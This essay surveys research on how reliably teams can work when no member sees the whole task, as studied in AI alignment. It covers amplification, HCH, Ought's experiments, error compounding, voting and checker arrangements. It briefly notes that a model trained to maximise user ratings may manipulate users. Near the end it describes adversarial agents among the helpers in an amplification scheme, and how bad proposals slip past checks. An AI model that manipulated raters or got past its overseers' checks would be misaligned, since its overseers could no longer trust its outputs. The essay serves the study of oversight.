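# The reliability of human teams in which no member sees the whole task

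## What is a decomposed team, and why do alignment researchers study it?

Sixty people can read a six-hundred-page novel in about the time one person needs for ten pages, but it is less obvious that they can then answer a question about it, such as why the heroine leaves her husband. Suppose a coordinator who has not opened the book asks each reader to write a short note on what happens between the couple in their ten pages. Six more people each condense ten of the notes into a paragraph, and the coordinator answers the question from those six paragraphs. No one involved has read more than ten pages of the novel, and the readers need not know which question the coordinator has to answer. If a remark on page 30 explains why the heroine leaves on page 540, the reader who has page 30 must decide to include it without knowing why it matters.

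A decomposed team is one whose members each do a small part of a task and see little or nothing of the rest. Members of most teams know more than this, even when the labour is finely divided. An engineer who designs the steering for an electric car knows that the product is a car, can guess what the engineer on the brakes will need, and can walk over and ask. A member of a decomposed team has only their own piece and whatever instructions came with it.

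Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) did something close to the novel example in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, though a language model did most of the reading. A simple program cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised batches of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. People trained the model by writing and comparing summaries of single pieces, which they could do quickly without having read the whole book. Collecting the same judgements from people who had read each book would have cost over fifty times as much per data point. The summaries contained important events, but they often left out others or missed the broader context. A late chapter can be hard to follow on its own, so the model also received its own earlier summaries, which made its work on each section slightly less isolated. Wu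 and colleagues left open how far ordinary tasks can be divided in this way.

### The supervision problem

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. They study decomposed teams because training a model requires someone to tell its good outputs from its bad ones, and for some tasks no single person can. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. A quick human judgment of a design may be far from the best one, and waiting to see how the system performs takes ten years. Trainers could instead use something easy to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, but a model trained hard to maximize that measure may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

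Their proposal is amplification, which means making a stronger problem solver by letting one person or model delegate sub-questions to many helpers. Call the person *H* and the model *X*. One cycle runs as follows:

1. *H* receives a question *Q* and writes a sub-question *Q*₁ whose answer would help.
2. A copy of *X* answers it with *A*₁. *H* reads the answer, asks *Q*₂, and carries on for a fixed number of rounds *k*.
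3. *H* combines the sub-answers into a final answer *A*. The record of the whole exchange is (*Q*, *Q*₁, *A*₁, …, *Q*ₖ, *A*ₖ, *A*).
4. *X* trains on many pairs (*Q*, *A*), and so learns to give directly the answer that *H* and the helpers reached together.
5. *H* starts again, now with better helpers.

At first *X* answers at random, so *H* is effectively working alone and gets only easy questions right. *X* learns to answer those, which lets *H* answer slightly harder questions by splitting them into easy ones. *X* then learns to answer the harder questions too, and the range of questions it can answer keeps growing. To save *H*'s time, a second model learns to imitate how *H* chooses sub-questions and combines answers, and it produces most of the training data. Training uses no outside score, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how *H* splits the questions and combines the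 answers.

*Factored Cognition*, by Ought, a San Francisco non-profit that later tested the idea on people, describes a thought experiment. The reader has fifteen minutes and a computer, and may delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets fifteen minutes, but works so fast that its answer arrives immediately. This is one step of amplification. If each copy can call on a hundred more, two steps involve about ten thousand copies and three steps about a million. At fifteen minutes each, the three-step version contains some 250,000 hours of thinking, or more than a century of full-time work by one person. Hiring a team that large would be impractical, so the scheme has a model imitate it one layer at a time.

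Paul Christiano's name for the limit of this process is HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with the help of a machine, and the machine answers every question exactly as that same person would if they had the machine too. Unrolled, this gives an unbounded tree of copies of one person. It cannot exist, since it needs endless copies and each must wait while everyone below finishes. It also produces nothing if the person at the top simply passes the question down unchanged, because every copy below would do the same. It needs people who answer what they can and send down only questions smaller than the one they received. As an ideal it is still useful, because it lets people ask how good the answers would be if the imitation were perfect and the only remaining limit were the division of the work. (William Saunders has since set apart several readings of HCH.)

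### Why the pieces are small

Researchers would divide the transit problem into short tasks, rather than have one person work on it for ten years, because a model learns from many examples. They can record thousands of people working for ten minutes each, but not thousands of ten-year projects. Ought goes further and says that recording explicit actions in narrow contexts is the only concrete way it knows to turn deliberation into training data.

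Isolation matters as well as brevity, because a model trained on a log of someone's work would have to guess at whatever they knew that the log doesn't record. A person who has worked on a problem for a month knows a great deal of this kind, while a person who has just opened a small piece has only general knowledge and what is on the screen. Small pieces also make mistakes easier to find. In the book-summary project, a person who doubted a statement in the final summary could trace it down the tree to the passage it came from.

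All this assumes that people can coordinate many small contributions into something better than one of them would produce alone. The experiments by Christiano and colleagues did not test this assumption, because a hand-written algorithm split up the tasks in place of a human. They used five artificial tasks, such as working out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of 64 items has run *k* times. That problem is easy to split, because the position after 2*k* shuffles can be found by finding it after *k* and then solving the same problem again from there. With the algorithm's help, the model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the algorithm per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. These results are good evidence that the training loop works, but as Christiano and colleagues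 say plainly, they are not evidence about people.

They argue that organisations often achieve far more than individuals can, and that copies of a model ought to be easier to coordinate than employees. The copies have no office politics or conflicting preferences to manage, and they can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel. The group need not be efficient, since the model can learn from a result even slightly better than one copy's.

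Successful organisations provide only limited evidence about decomposed teams, though, because their staff usually know what the firm makes and what the current project is for. Staff also talk informally and learn on the job for years. To learn whether the same division of labour works without this context, researchers have to remove it and observe the results.

### Ought's programme

Factored cognition is Ought's name for doing a thinking task by dividing it into small sub-tasks, each solvable without knowing the wider context. The hypothesis is that complex cognitive tasks in general can be done this way, with sub-tasks divided again until each is easy enough for someone with a few minutes. In its ambitious form, the hypothesis is that a large enough tree of such workers could match, and perhaps exceed, one capable person working for a long time on nearly any important problem.

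The requirement that sub-tasks be self-contained is the most important part of this hypothesis. If the overall task is a hard physics problem, a person could solve a self-contained sub-task without having seen the problem or knowing that it concerns physics. The question "Does this step follow from the argument so far?" is self-contained only if the argument is included, and if the argument is long, the sub-task is no longer small. Ought's short description specifies "small and mostly context-free contributions", so the strictness of the requirement depends largely on how much context "mostly" allows.

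The main tool was Mosaic, a web app for building trees of questions and answers. A participant opens a workspace that contains one question. They can answer it, make notes, or write sub-questions, each of which becomes a new workspace for somebody else. Participants share long documents as pointers, which are links they can pass along without opening, so a question about a book does not have to contain the book. As of July 2018, Ought had tried this only informally, with one user at a time. By the end of the year, Mosaic had an automatic scheduler, added after a human manager had found the job harder than expected. It also had limits on the time spent in each workspace or the number of characters passing in and out of it.

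Ought (2018) reported about 100 participant-hours of experiments in the second half of that year. Half went to Mosaic and half to Relay, in which programmers took ten-minute turns at a shared problem. The Mosaic half consisted of seven one-hour sessions, each with seven to ten people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, generally with 90 seconds per workspace. The time limit made people frantic, and Ought came to prefer character limits. Overhead was a larger obstacle, because a question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when divided. The groups therefore solved only a few of the questions they attempted in their one-hour sessions.

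Ought's remedy was to add "oracles", participants with full background information and no time limit. An oracle directly answers the sub-questions that everyone already expects a decomposed team to manage, so the other participants can spend their hours on the doubtful ones. This sensibly saves time, but it changes what a success means. If a team with oracles gets the right answer, then the difficult parts can be done in pieces, provided that someone who has seen everything answers the rest correctly. Participants without that full view might still have sometimes gotten the easy parts wrong. The experimenters also have to be right about which parts are easy.

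Ought concluded cautiously from the year's work that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the participants would probably learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and more time per question. The people who made this forecast had watched the sessions but had not measured a success rate.

In 2019 the emphasis moved from producing answers to judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to say what a music critic thinks of an album but may read at most 650 characters, so the judge relies on experts who have read the whole review. In *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Evans announced results from participants who each judged a single step of an argument. The human experiments ended there, around the start of 2020. Ought then turned to language models, and later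 entries on its *Updates* page include the research assistant Elicit and a software library for dividing tasks among model calls.

### What reliability means here

The reliability of a decomposed team is the share of attempts in which its final result is correct or meets the stated standard, regardless of speed or cost. A team that spent two hours on every ten-minute question and always got it right would be perfectly reliable, and by Christiano and colleagues' argument, the wasted time would not disqualify it. Measured reliability can depend heavily on the standard chosen. Wu and colleagues found that their model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5% of books. The share would be far higher if the standard were only a sensible account of the plot.

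Discussions of these teams often do not distinguish between whether a team can do a task at all, how often it gets the task right, and whether it keeps trying to do what was asked.

In principle, a decomposed team can do any task that a computer can. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, used a sister tool of Mosaic's to show that arbitrary computation can run as a series of questions and answers. It is harder to tell whether people who see only fragments of a task can come up with the right questions, and a failed experiment does not settle this. In Ought's *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session in 2022, the staff recalled that after a failure they found it hard to know whether they should have simplified the task further or whether decomposition did not solve the problem.

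Measuring how often the team is right requires counting its successes over many tasks. Sixty readers may explain the heroine's departure correctly and then fail on the next nine novels. Even in Christiano and colleagues' tidy artificial tasks, accuracy fell slightly with each added level of division, because each correct answer depended on several correct answers from the level below.

Staying directed at the question is a separate requirement. Besides making ordinary mistakes such as skipping a line, a reader who wants the husband to come out well can leave his cruelty out of the note, and the coordinator, who has not seen the page, cannot notice. The work can also drift when everyone is honest. A request for the reasons behind a departure can turn, two levels down, into a request for the history of a marriage, which sixty people then supply with great accuracy. Christiano and colleagues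 can assume much of this away for copies of a model that train only to solve the problem they are given. Whether human members stay directed at the question remains open. Good scores on exam questions do little to settle it, because the questions for which anyone would want amplification, unlike exam questions, have no answer keys.

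## Which tasks can be divided among people who never see the whole?

Hundreds of millions of computers on the internet each need a unique name, but the people who name them don't need to see the full list. Saltzer (1996) gives the example of ginger.lcs.mit.edu in his suggestions for classroom discussion of Herbert Simon's work on complexity. One body set up "edu" and let others choose the names inside it. One of those names was "mit", and MIT's network group created "lcs" within it for a laboratory. Whoever named the machine "ginger" only had to check that the laboratory did not already have a machine with that name.

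This task divides well because each person needs to know almost nothing about anyone else's work. The interface, which is what one person's piece must pass to another's for the pieces to fit together, is a single short name.

Thinking tasks have interfaces too, and a good piece of such a task has a useful result much shorter than the work behind it. Someone who studies a chess position for an hour learns dozens of small things about it and could not pass them all on in a few lines. But if they are asked only whether to move the bishop to e5, they may find that the move loses in four turns. The coordinator then needs to know only that the move loses, however long the analysis took.

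Large computer programs are hard to divide because a line in one place can depend on lines anywhere else, and each procedure gets harder to write as the program grows. If an amateur can write a fifty-line procedure in an hour, 900,000 lines at the same rate would take 18,000 hours, or six weeks for a hundred amateurs working thirty hours a week, but no real project would go this fast. If the program splits into three parts that exchange only a few well-specified items, each team's job is only slightly harder than writing a separate program of 300,000 lines. The teams still have to divide their own parts further, and those smaller pieces may depend on each other much more than the three parts do.

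### Near-decomposability

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) calls this kind of structure nearly decomposable, meaning that the interactions among its subsystems are weak, though not negligible, compared with the interactions inside them. As a result, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short time and depends on them only in an aggregate way over a long time.

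His example is a perfectly insulated building. The walls between its rooms let a little heat through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Let *r*ᵢⱼ be the rate at which heat flows from cubicle *i* to cubicle *j* for each degree of difference between them. This rate is large if the two share a partition, small if a room wall separates them, and zero if they do not touch. In a table of these rates that lists the cubicles room by room, all the large values fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every value outside the blocks is below some small bound ε. Once each room has settled, one temperature reading per room is enough to describe how the whole building behaves.

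In a decomposed team, a room is like one member's piece of the task, and the thermometer reading is like that member's report. The coordinator can ignore the cubicles in each room because only the room's temperature affects the rest of the building.

Simon points out that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that a smaller ε leaves fewer still. He nevertheless finds the property common in nature and in organisations, where departmental boundaries act much like the walls. He argues that complex things form far more quickly from stable parts, so most of the ones we see are of this kind. This is a good reason to expect near-decomposability in cells and companies, but a weaker reason to expect it in a question that somebody happens to want answered.

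### The two watchmakers

Simon illustrates the advantage of stable parts with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose customers keep telephoning them. Each builds watches of about 1,000 parts. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of those into a watch. He completes 111 assemblies per watch (100 + 10 + 1), but an interruption makes him lose only the one he is working on.

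Suppose a watchmaker has a 1% chance of being interrupted while adding each part. Tempus would finish a 1,000-part watch without interruption about four times in 100,000 attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora would finish a ten-part assembly about nine times in ten (0.99¹⁰). Simon calculated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora.

The figure is too high by a factor of two, as Saltzer shows with a derivation that he credits largely to Tom Leighton. Adding the *k*th part takes *T* = 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and before each try the watchmaker must have the previous *k* − 1 parts in place. If *S*ₖ is the expected number of steps needed to assemble *k* parts, then

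*S*ₖ = *T* + *T* · *S*ₖ₋₁, with *S*₀ = 0,

which gives

*S*ₖ = *T* (*T*ᵏ − 1) / (*T* − 1).

Tempus therefore needs 2,316,257 steps per watch. Hora needs about 10.6 steps for each assembly and 1,174 for the watch, so he is 1,973 times as fast. Simon had in effect counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, the average number lost when the phone rings, but most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten.

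Hora's whole advantage is that his assemblies hold together when he puts them down. The equivalent in a team is a partial result that stays right whatever the other members find. A reader's note on ten pages of a novel stays right only if nothing later in the book changes what the note should have included.

Simon applies the idea to problem solving with the example of a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief who tries combinations blindly will need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the thief needs about 500. Ten thieves who never spoke to each other could open the faulty safe by taking one dial each. This would not work on a safe without the fault, because no thief could tell when their own dial was right. So besides a short interface, a good division needs a way to check each piece without the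 rest.

The watchmaker story also starts with a division that already works. In practice someone has to find one, and Saltzer warns that the right hierarchy can be very hard to distinguish from thousands of equally plausible wrong ones. A coordinator who knows only the question, and none of the material, has little basis for choosing.

### Knowledge that turns out to matter later

Suppose you have been silent for half an hour in a meeting when a colleague proposes something you tried last week. You tell them at once that it failed. You could not have put this in a report beforehand, because you did not know that anyone would propose it. A member of a decomposed team delivers a report and leaves, so no one warns a coordinator who is later about to make the same mistake.

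The coordinator can send out another question only after realising there is something to ask. One partial remedy is to show every new proposal to many fresh helpers and ask each what could be wrong with it. They can raise objections that a well-informed stranger could raise, but they won't know what an earlier helper learned unless that helper wrote it down and somebody knows where to look.

Engineers meet the same difficulty as "leaky abstractions", simplified descriptions of a component that omit something that later matters. When a team builds an instrument that contains a laser, the best fix for a laser problem may be a different algorithm for processing the signal. A problem with a chip may disappear when somebody realises that the customer never needed the specified speed. Ten people can design a better instrument than any one of them could, but they do so by constantly explaining things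 to each other, until they understand much of each other's work. If a hundred people each did a tenth as much, without these conversations, the laser specialist would keep trying to improve a laser that was already good enough.

People who doubt that thinking can be divided often start with ordinary companies, which offer a large body of evidence. When a business owner and a lawyer draw up a contract, the owner knows what the business needs and the lawyer knows the law. An owner who was also an expert in contracts would probably write a better one, because much of what the owner knows never reaches the lawyer. A product designer who can program has the same advantage over a designer and a programmer working together. Firms would profit greatly from closing this gap and have had centuries to try, but no general method exists. Sceptics who reasoned this way expected Ought's ten-minute programming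 relays to fail, and took the results as confirmation.

The examples are good evidence that information gets lost at interfaces even when both people are competent and can talk freely. Preventing them from talking should make this worse. The examples are weaker evidence that a decomposed team must fail, because a company has to pay for every hour of coordination and can't afford to have fifty people question the owner about every clause. A scheme built on cheap copies of a model perhaps could. Some of the trouble in firms may also come from employees having different goals. Some work clearly can be divided. Production lines run on narrow tasks, and so do markets in standard parts, where a buyer needs to know only the specification and the price.

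The context that employees share is one reason to discount the success of large firms as evidence for factored cognition. Another is that a hundred people can always do at least as much as one, because one of them could do the whole job alone. A firm's output is therefore evidence only if no employee did a large share of the thinking.

### Can insight pass through small pieces?

Someone at least knows the information about a laser before it gets lost. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how a team could arrive at an idea that none of its members has time to understand. He imagines helpers who each work for a single day, begin with arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. He cannot see how any number of them would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method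 of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without writing out the full table of them.

Yudkowsky chose this example because he knows of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use the method in an engineering design, let alone invent it. A second derivative is easier, since a novice can grasp it as acceleration. The helpers could still carry out the steps of a larger procedure mechanically, like the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules to produce replies in Chinese that he does not understand. Yudkowsky remarks that this man cannot express his own taste in restaurant orders. Similarly, helpers who only follow rules cannot notice when the larger procedure goes wrong, even if they mean well.

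Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the essay, treats this as an empirical disagreement about how far thinking can be divided. He proposes testing it on simple tasks where the two expect different results. He also suggests, in the discussion below the essay, that knowledge might be spread over many people by giving a theory the form "whatever satisfies both constraint *A* and constraint *B*" and making one person responsible for *A* and another for *B*. He claims that anything people can write down formally, including calculus, can be divided this way, and that intuition mostly helps people reach the same conclusions faster.

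A flash of insight is harder to write down. Christiano's substitute is a search in which some helpers propose many candidate solutions and others evaluate them. This moves the difficulty into the evaluation. The evaluators must be able to divide their own work and avoid accepting a candidate that merely looks right, a mistake that becomes more likely as the search gets larger. This seems feasible for a mathematical proof, where each step has a definite standard, but it is much less clear that evaluators of a transit system design would have a comparable standard to go by.

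One participant in the discussion accepted that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could probably reproduce a year of one scientist's work, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could reproduce even a week of it. The difference is that if a newcomer needs a day or two to absorb what the others have found, a week leaves time to add to it and ten minutes does not. If this is right, the smallest workable piece depends on how much of the earlier work a person must understand before contributing, which may be a great deal for research.

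Christiano thought there was a good chance that people could learn to break up tasks like Yudkowsky's, and if so, he hoped for good demonstrations within a year or two. When a reader asked about them two years later, he called the progress reasonable but much slower than he had hoped. The problems being studied at that point were easier than the original example. This counts somewhat against his view, although slow progress on a hard experiment does not show that people can't learn to break up such tasks.

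### Skills that work only on the whole task

People learn many skills by practising on complete cases, and they can apply what they learned only to other complete cases. For example, a fluent speaker can hear at once that a translated sentence is clumsy, but can't use this ability when given isolated words one at a time.

Christiano credits Wei Dai with turning this observation into what he calls a tight impossibility argument. If a skill exists only in how someone's brain responds to whole tasks, a team whose members never see a whole task cannot use it, even if every member has it. Christiano accepts the argument. The team would have to rebuild the skill in explicit steps and, where the skill depends on facts about the world, collect those facts again. He thinks the important question is whether people who never had the skill could work out a good procedure for the task, given the relevant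 data.

A team of expert translators who each see only part of the task might therefore do no better than careful beginners with good dictionaries. How much of the experts' advantage is lost depends on the task. When people check a long calculation, they already prefer written steps to trained intuition, because others can follow the steps and find the mistake. But nobody has a comparable procedure for deciding whether a sentence sounds natural.

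### Does one indivisible piece spoil the whole?

Any large task contains many smaller ones, and each of these has to be divided again until the pieces are small enough to assign. Sceptics argue that if even one of these tasks cannot be divided without losing a crucial consideration, the final answer will be wrong. They conclude that dividing the work cannot be relied on, since such tasks surely exist.

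This argument defeats the claim that people can do every thinking task in small, nearly context-free pieces, but a given task may still divide fully, as choosing computer names and opening the faulty safe do. Someone who wants to use a decomposed team for one particular job has to show only that this job divides. Relying on such teams to supervise AI systems in general requires the much broader claim, so the argument is a serious threat to that plan.

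Even an "indivisible" piece, one that nobody can split into ten-minute jobs, may be something one person can finish in a week. The team can then allow a week for it, although longer pieces make the team more like an ordinary one. There may also be another route to the answer that avoids the piece altogether.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

A task can be divided well and still fail where its parts meet. Mars Climate Orbiter, a NASA weather satellite launched in December 1998, was due to enter orbit around Mars on 23 September 1999. Lockheed Martin engineers in Denver operated the spacecraft, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California calculated its path. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the failure to a file passed between the two groups.

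The spacecraft carried spinning flywheels and occasionally fired small thrusters to keep them within their working range. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off its path. A program on the ground calculated the strength of the push and put it in a file for the navigators. A written specification required newton-seconds, but the program delivered pound-seconds. Spaceflight Now reported that the contractor had supplied the data in English units although the contract called for metric ones. One pound of force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigators' software underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45.

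The interface was about as simple as an interface can be, a number with a unit, and somebody had written it down. A person who saw only the file would have had no reason to doubt it, since a number in the wrong unit looks like any other number. What should have saved the mission was a check from outside, and NASA describes several that failed:

- The investigators found no sign that anyone had tested the ground program from end to end against the specification.
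- Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. Within about a week of starting to use them in April, the navigators could see that something was off.
- The navigators could measure the spacecraft's motion directly only along the line to Earth, and the thrusters pushed mostly across that line.
- The spacecraft made the same calculation on board, in the right units, and sent the results home. The navigators learned of this only long after launch.
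- The thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected, partly because engineers had dropped a planned daily flip of the spacecraft. Nobody told the navigators.

The navigators had planned a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. In the final week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170, and an hour before arrival it was as low as 110. The spacecraft could survive an approach as low as about 80 kilometres. Staff discussed an emergency correction but had not prepared one. Later calculations put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres.

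In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, the laboratory's director, Edward Stone, blamed "our inability to recognize and correct this simple error". The division of labour was workable, since the same operations project was also flying Mars Global Surveyor, which was safely in orbit. But the navigators had raised their worries informally and by email, and the spacecraft engineers had not understood them. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators went over the discrepancies with the spacecraft engineers, and the error, a wrong unit, was found two days later. For the next mission, the investigators recommended comparing several navigation methods, holding a short daily meeting of the whole team, and seating a navigator with the engineers who controlled the spacecraft.

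## How fast do errors add up, and how much can voting repair?

On Mars Climate Orbiter, one wrong unit in one file spoiled the work of two groups of engineers. Any task where every step has to be right carries the same risk, which grows with each step.

Suppose a task has *n* steps, all of them necessary, and each has a chance *e* of going wrong whatever happens in the others. As with the parts of Tempus's watch, the chances of success multiply, so the whole chain is right with probability

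(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

A team whose members err 1% of the time will get a 100-step chain right in about 37% of attempts. With 69 steps, it will succeed about half the time. To get 95% of 100-step chains right, its members could make only about one error in 2,000 steps.

The *n* in this formula is the number of steps that the result depends on, which may be much smaller than the team. The novel-reading team had 67 members, including the six condensers and the coordinator. If the answer depended on all of them and each erred 1% of the time, it would be right about half the time. But if the heroine's reasons appear only on pages 30 and 540, the answer depends on two readers, two condensers and the coordinator, although nobody knows in advance which five people need to be careful. The answer is then right 95% of the time, as long as nobody else's note misleads the coordinator.

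The formula also assumes that errors occur independently at each step. If one person did all 100 steps, and misread the instructions and got every step wrong in one attempt out of 100, the average error rate per step would still be 1%, but 99% of attempts would succeed. Dividing the work among strangers spreads the same number of errors over many more attempts.

### Voting on each step

Redundancy means giving the same piece to several members and combining their answers, as the organisers of mathematical tables did when they had two people calculate each value separately. If three people do a step and the team takes the majority answer, the step goes wrong only when at least two of them err. Exactly two err with probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*), and all three err with probability *e*³, so the majority's error is

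3*e*² − 2*e*³.

When each person errs 1% of the time, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time, and the share of 100-step chains that come out right rises from 37% to 97%. Longer chains need more voters:

| Steps in the chain | One person per step | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99.7% | 99.99% |
| 100 | 37% | 97% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 74% | 99% |

The team has to vote after every step to get these figures. If three people each worked through all 100 steps alone and compared only their final answers, at least two would be right 30% of the time, which is worse than one person's 37%. Small pieces would therefore help even if people could read more in ten minutes, because a vote can catch an error before anyone builds on it.

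The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the theory in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures that he gave in 1952 and published in 1956. He wanted to build a dependable machine out of parts that sometimes fail. His method was to feed the same information to three identical machines and pass their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that repeats whatever at least two of its three inputs agree on. This organ is as unreliable as everything else. If it fails with probability ε, and each of its inputs is wrong with probability η, its output is wrong with probability

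ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Even with perfect inputs, the error rate after a vote can't fall below ε, the error rate of the last component, because nothing corrects that component's mistakes. In a team, the last component is whoever combines the answers. If that person errs 1% of the time, as the other members do, a step is wrong 1.03% of the time after the vote. Only 36% of 100-step chains then come out right, so the team gains nothing from tripling its work. This matters little for arithmetic, because a program can count three identical answers almost without error. But deciding whether three differently worded notes agree is much like writing them, and people will make mistakes at a similar rate.

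Von Neumann also considered steps that combine three different inputs, as a coordinator does with three different sub-answers. The errors then add up to as much as ε + 3η, and the machine has to vote again to reduce them. This works throughout a machine of his design only if each component fails less than 0.73% of the time. Even under the best conditions, components that fail more than one time in six will eventually make any result no better than a coin toss. His construction roughly triples the number of components for each extra layer of depth, so ten layers would take about 59,000 times as many, and he called it impractical. He avoided the floor at ε with a different design that carries every message on a large bundle of lines. A team could imitate this by keeping many versions of each answer all the way up the tree, though that adds a great deal of work for people.

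### Mistakes that voters share

The 97% figure holds only if the three voters err independently. Voting does not remove correlated errors, which are mistakes that several members tend to make together. If each voter still errs 1% of the time, but half of those errors are shared by all three, every step has a 0.5% chance of a shared error and a much smaller chance that two separate errors coincide. Only about 60% of 100-step chains then come out right. A million voters per step would raise this to just 61%, because the shared errors would remain and 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.61.

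Voters who never speak to each other can still share mistakes. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists causes that act on several voters at once, such as the same witness report, the same concepts and methods, or a hot and noisy room. Keeping the members of a decomposed team apart stops them from copying each other, but everyone who votes on a piece reads the same text, so they all lack any fact it leaves out. For example, three navigators working separately from Mars Climate Orbiter's file would have agreed on the wrong path.

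A coordinator who has some pieces with known answers can estimate how many errors are shared by giving each of those pieces to two people and counting how often both are wrong. If each person errs 1% of the time, independently of the other, both should be wrong on about one piece in 10,000. If half of their errors are shared, both will be wrong on about 50 in 10,000.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) made a similar count for language models, comparing 15 of them on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select it. The agreement on wrong options is more telling than the comparison with the best model,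 which is a little unfair to voting because 14 weaker models also had a vote and nobody would know which model was best without an answer key.

Models' errors also seem to become more correlated as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both missed. These results do not measure how often people share mistakes, but they are a poor sign for plans that rely on many copies of one model.

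### When most voters are wrong

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved the first theorem about such votes in 1785. It assumes that voters choose between two options, one of them correct, and that each voter independently has the same chance of being right, above one half. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of 11, and 98% in a group of 101.

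When independent voters are each wrong more often than right, adding voters makes the group more likely to choose the wrong answer. If each voter is right 40% of the time, a majority vote among three is right only 35% of the time, and a majority vote among 11 about 25%.

Over all questions, competent people are probably right more often than not. But *Jury Theorems* points out a tension between Condorcet's two conditions, that votes are independent and that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. Votes become independent only once we hold fixed everything the voters share, including the evidence in front of them. In some cases that evidence comes from a witness who seems honest but lies, and most voters are then wrong. So the two conditions are rarely both true of real decisions.

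For example, suppose each member is right 99% of the time on ordinary questions, but only 20% of the time on the one question in ten that contains a trap. One member alone is right on about 91% of all questions. A very large crowd of such members, voting independently on each question, is right on nearly all the ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all the traps, so it scores about 90%. Voting corrects the random slips, but the majority also overrules the few members who see the trap.

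### Checks in series

A team can have other people check work instead of repeating it. A checker can pass bad work or reject good work, and the arrangement of the checkers determines which mistake the team makes more often. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), Sah and Stiglitz studied this for organisations that decide which projects to fund.

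Sah and Stiglitz compared two bureaus in series, where a project goes ahead only if both accept it, with two firms in parallel, where a project that one firm rejects can go to the other. If a single checker accepts a project with probability *p*, two in series accept it with probability *p*², and two in parallel with probability 2*p* − *p*². If each checker accepts 90% of good projects and 20% of bad ones, two in series accept 81% of the good and only 4% of the bad, while two in parallel accept 99% of the good but also 36% of the bad. The series arrangement always accepts less of both, so neither is better in general. They found that parallel checking does relatively better when more of the projects are good, because there are fewer bad ones to let through.

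People who supervise a powerful AI system would usually rather reject a good proposal than accept a dangerous one, so checks in series look attractive. The weakest-link rule puts all the checks in series, accepting the whole only if every step is accepted. But this rejects many valid arguments when they are long. If each step has one checker, who passes sound steps 95% of the time, a valid 20-step argument is accepted only 36% of the time. If one step is bad and its checker passes it 20% of the time, the argument is accepted about 8% of the time. Having three checkers vote on each step, if they err independently, would raise the acceptance rate for the valid argument to 86% but leave the rate for the flawed one almost unchanged, at about 9%.

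Searching through many candidates weakens a series of checks, because each new candidate is another chance for an error to get through. If each bad proposal has a 4% chance of fooling both checkers, a team that reviews 50 of them has about an 87% chance of letting at least one through.

Economists have tended to see cost as the main limit on checking. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) claims that enough fallible deciders, arranged in the right way, can decide perfectly as long as they do better than chance, and that only the cost prevents this. Sah (1991) compares this to the Moore-Shannon theorem, a result about building reliable systems from unreliable components, but adds that the result depends on having infinitely many components. Cheap copies of a model would make the cost much less of an obstacle, but adding identical checkers would not remove the mistakes they share.

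### Reliability amplification

An amplified person or model relies on many helpers, and the result may go wrong if any of them does. With ten helpers who each have a 1% chance of behaving badly, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one will. If such systems serve as the helpers in another round, the risk grows again, and after a few rounds failure is close to certain.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed a remedy called reliability amplification, aimed more at bad behaviour than at slips. He imagines a pool of agents in which a small share ε are adversaries and the rest mean well and behave acceptably in every situation. The aim is to combine several agents, drawn at random, to make a decision that goes wrong with a probability much lower than ε.

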